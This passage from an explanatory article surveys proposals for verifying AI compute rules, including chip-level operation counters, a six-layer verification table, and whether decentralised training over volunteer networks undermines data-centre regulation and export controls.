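Chips could also count their own operations, which would give an overseer each machine's total without assuming a utilisation rate. Ansari describes a design in which small security circuits across the chip deduct each operation from a licensed allowance. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use at most half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development,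 followed by another four years before enough chips had the feature. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but they are for debugging, and software can access them too easily for an overseer to rely on them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organise most of these ideas into six "layers", each a set of methods that could, if fully developed, check whether the declarations are accurate and complete. Using several layers would provide backup if one failed. The table shows what each layer would require and whether an overseer could use it on a rented machine whose owner and address are unknown.

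| Layer | What it requires | State and main weakness | On an anonymous rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that run only approved system software and log their work | Partly available; researchers have repeatedly broken such features | Only if the owner has a suitable chip and cannot disable or tamper with the feature |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables between chips | Still needs development; may require new hardware | No, because someone has to install them |
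| Physical sensors, with repeated work | Sensors at each site and a computer that both sides trust | Early tests; leaves a margin of error | No, for the same reason |
| Whistleblower programmes | People who know about a violation and can report it safely | Usable soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Only if someone besides the renter knows what is running |
| Interviews with staff | Known staff whom inspectors may question | Usable soon; people may lie successfully | No, until the overseer identifies someone |
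| National intelligence | No co-operation from the owner | In use by states; other countries cannot easily check the findings | Possible, though probably not for every small machine |

The first layer could be very expensive if existing chips turn out to be insecure. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The sensors would be much cheaper, but a precise check might need millions of them, one for every AI chip in every data centre. Satellite images, financial records and supplier information could also help, but Baker and colleagues treat these only as supplements because a determined violator could get around them.

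The three layers that depend on people rest on the assumption that large AI projects have large staffs. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine the layers based on chips and sensors. They expect the other layers to keep working, since such a network would probably involve many accomplices.

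This is plausible for a training run that recruits the public, because its organisers have to announce it to strangers and an overseer can read the announcement. It is less plausible for someone who rents machines from providers who don't know what they are hosting. If a few people run a stolen model on one machine, there may be no one else to interview. Baker and colleagues think that only the chip features and network taps might be precise enough to check such small-scale use of a powerful model.

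Estimates of when all this could be ready vary by method. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that decentralised training works almost as well as ordinary training, so their plan would put purpose-built verification hardware in small data centres as well as large ones. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least developed. He also warns that they may arrive too late, because they depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated in a few companies.

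Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, although they too think most of the mechanisms need years of research. They argue that countries can often make up for technology that isn't ready by giving inspectors more access. An overseer of an open network can't get that access from an owner it hasn't identified.

### Does decentralised training undermine regulation?

Many proposals for regulating AI assume that powerful models come from a few large data centres. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit what such regulation can control. If volunteers can train a model of a given size over the internet, controlling the large data centres will not prevent others from training models of that size. But Epoch AI does not expect volunteers to match the frontier this decade, so regulation could still cover the largest models.

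On present figures, the strictest proposed ban would begin at only about twice the compute used for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI expects better chips and algorithms to keep decentralised models from falling very far behind. A fixed compute limit also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with the same compute.

Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about detection and control. A large data centre is easy to notice, and a government can order its owner to stop a training run. A fully peer-to-peer network would have no obvious person to hold responsible and no off switch. They see a similar problem with inference if such a network also served the model.

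The networks of 2026 still depend on companies that an overseer could approach, such as Pluralis, Targon and Cloudflare. Most large decentralised runs therefore still have an off switch, though they could lose it if developers achieve their aims.

Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect export controls to remain useful. New training methods let people use chips in more places but don't reduce the number of chips required. Large companies can also adopt any improvement the volunteers discover and afford more of the best hardware. Kryś and colleagues suggest that future controls pay more attention to memory speed and to the equipment that connects chips within a machine.

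Officials can apply export controls without knowing what a chip will run. The controls can slow the growth of a country's computing power, but they provide no information about chips already there. They also do little about networks built from gaming cards that anyone can buy legally.

Supporters of open networks see some features that worry regulators as benefits. If only a few companies can afford to train advanced models, those companies and the governments that supervise them decide who may use AI and for what. Kryś and colleagues take this argument seriously and note that models owned by many people could protect individuals and smaller countries from economic and political dependence. Decentralised training could also use private records, such as conversations or data from cars, without the owners handing them to a central company.

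Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and give too much control to whoever runs the system. They propose limiting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the chips themselves. The size limit would protect most people who rent or lend a few GPUs, but it would also leave an overseer without information about the small machines that together make up an open network.
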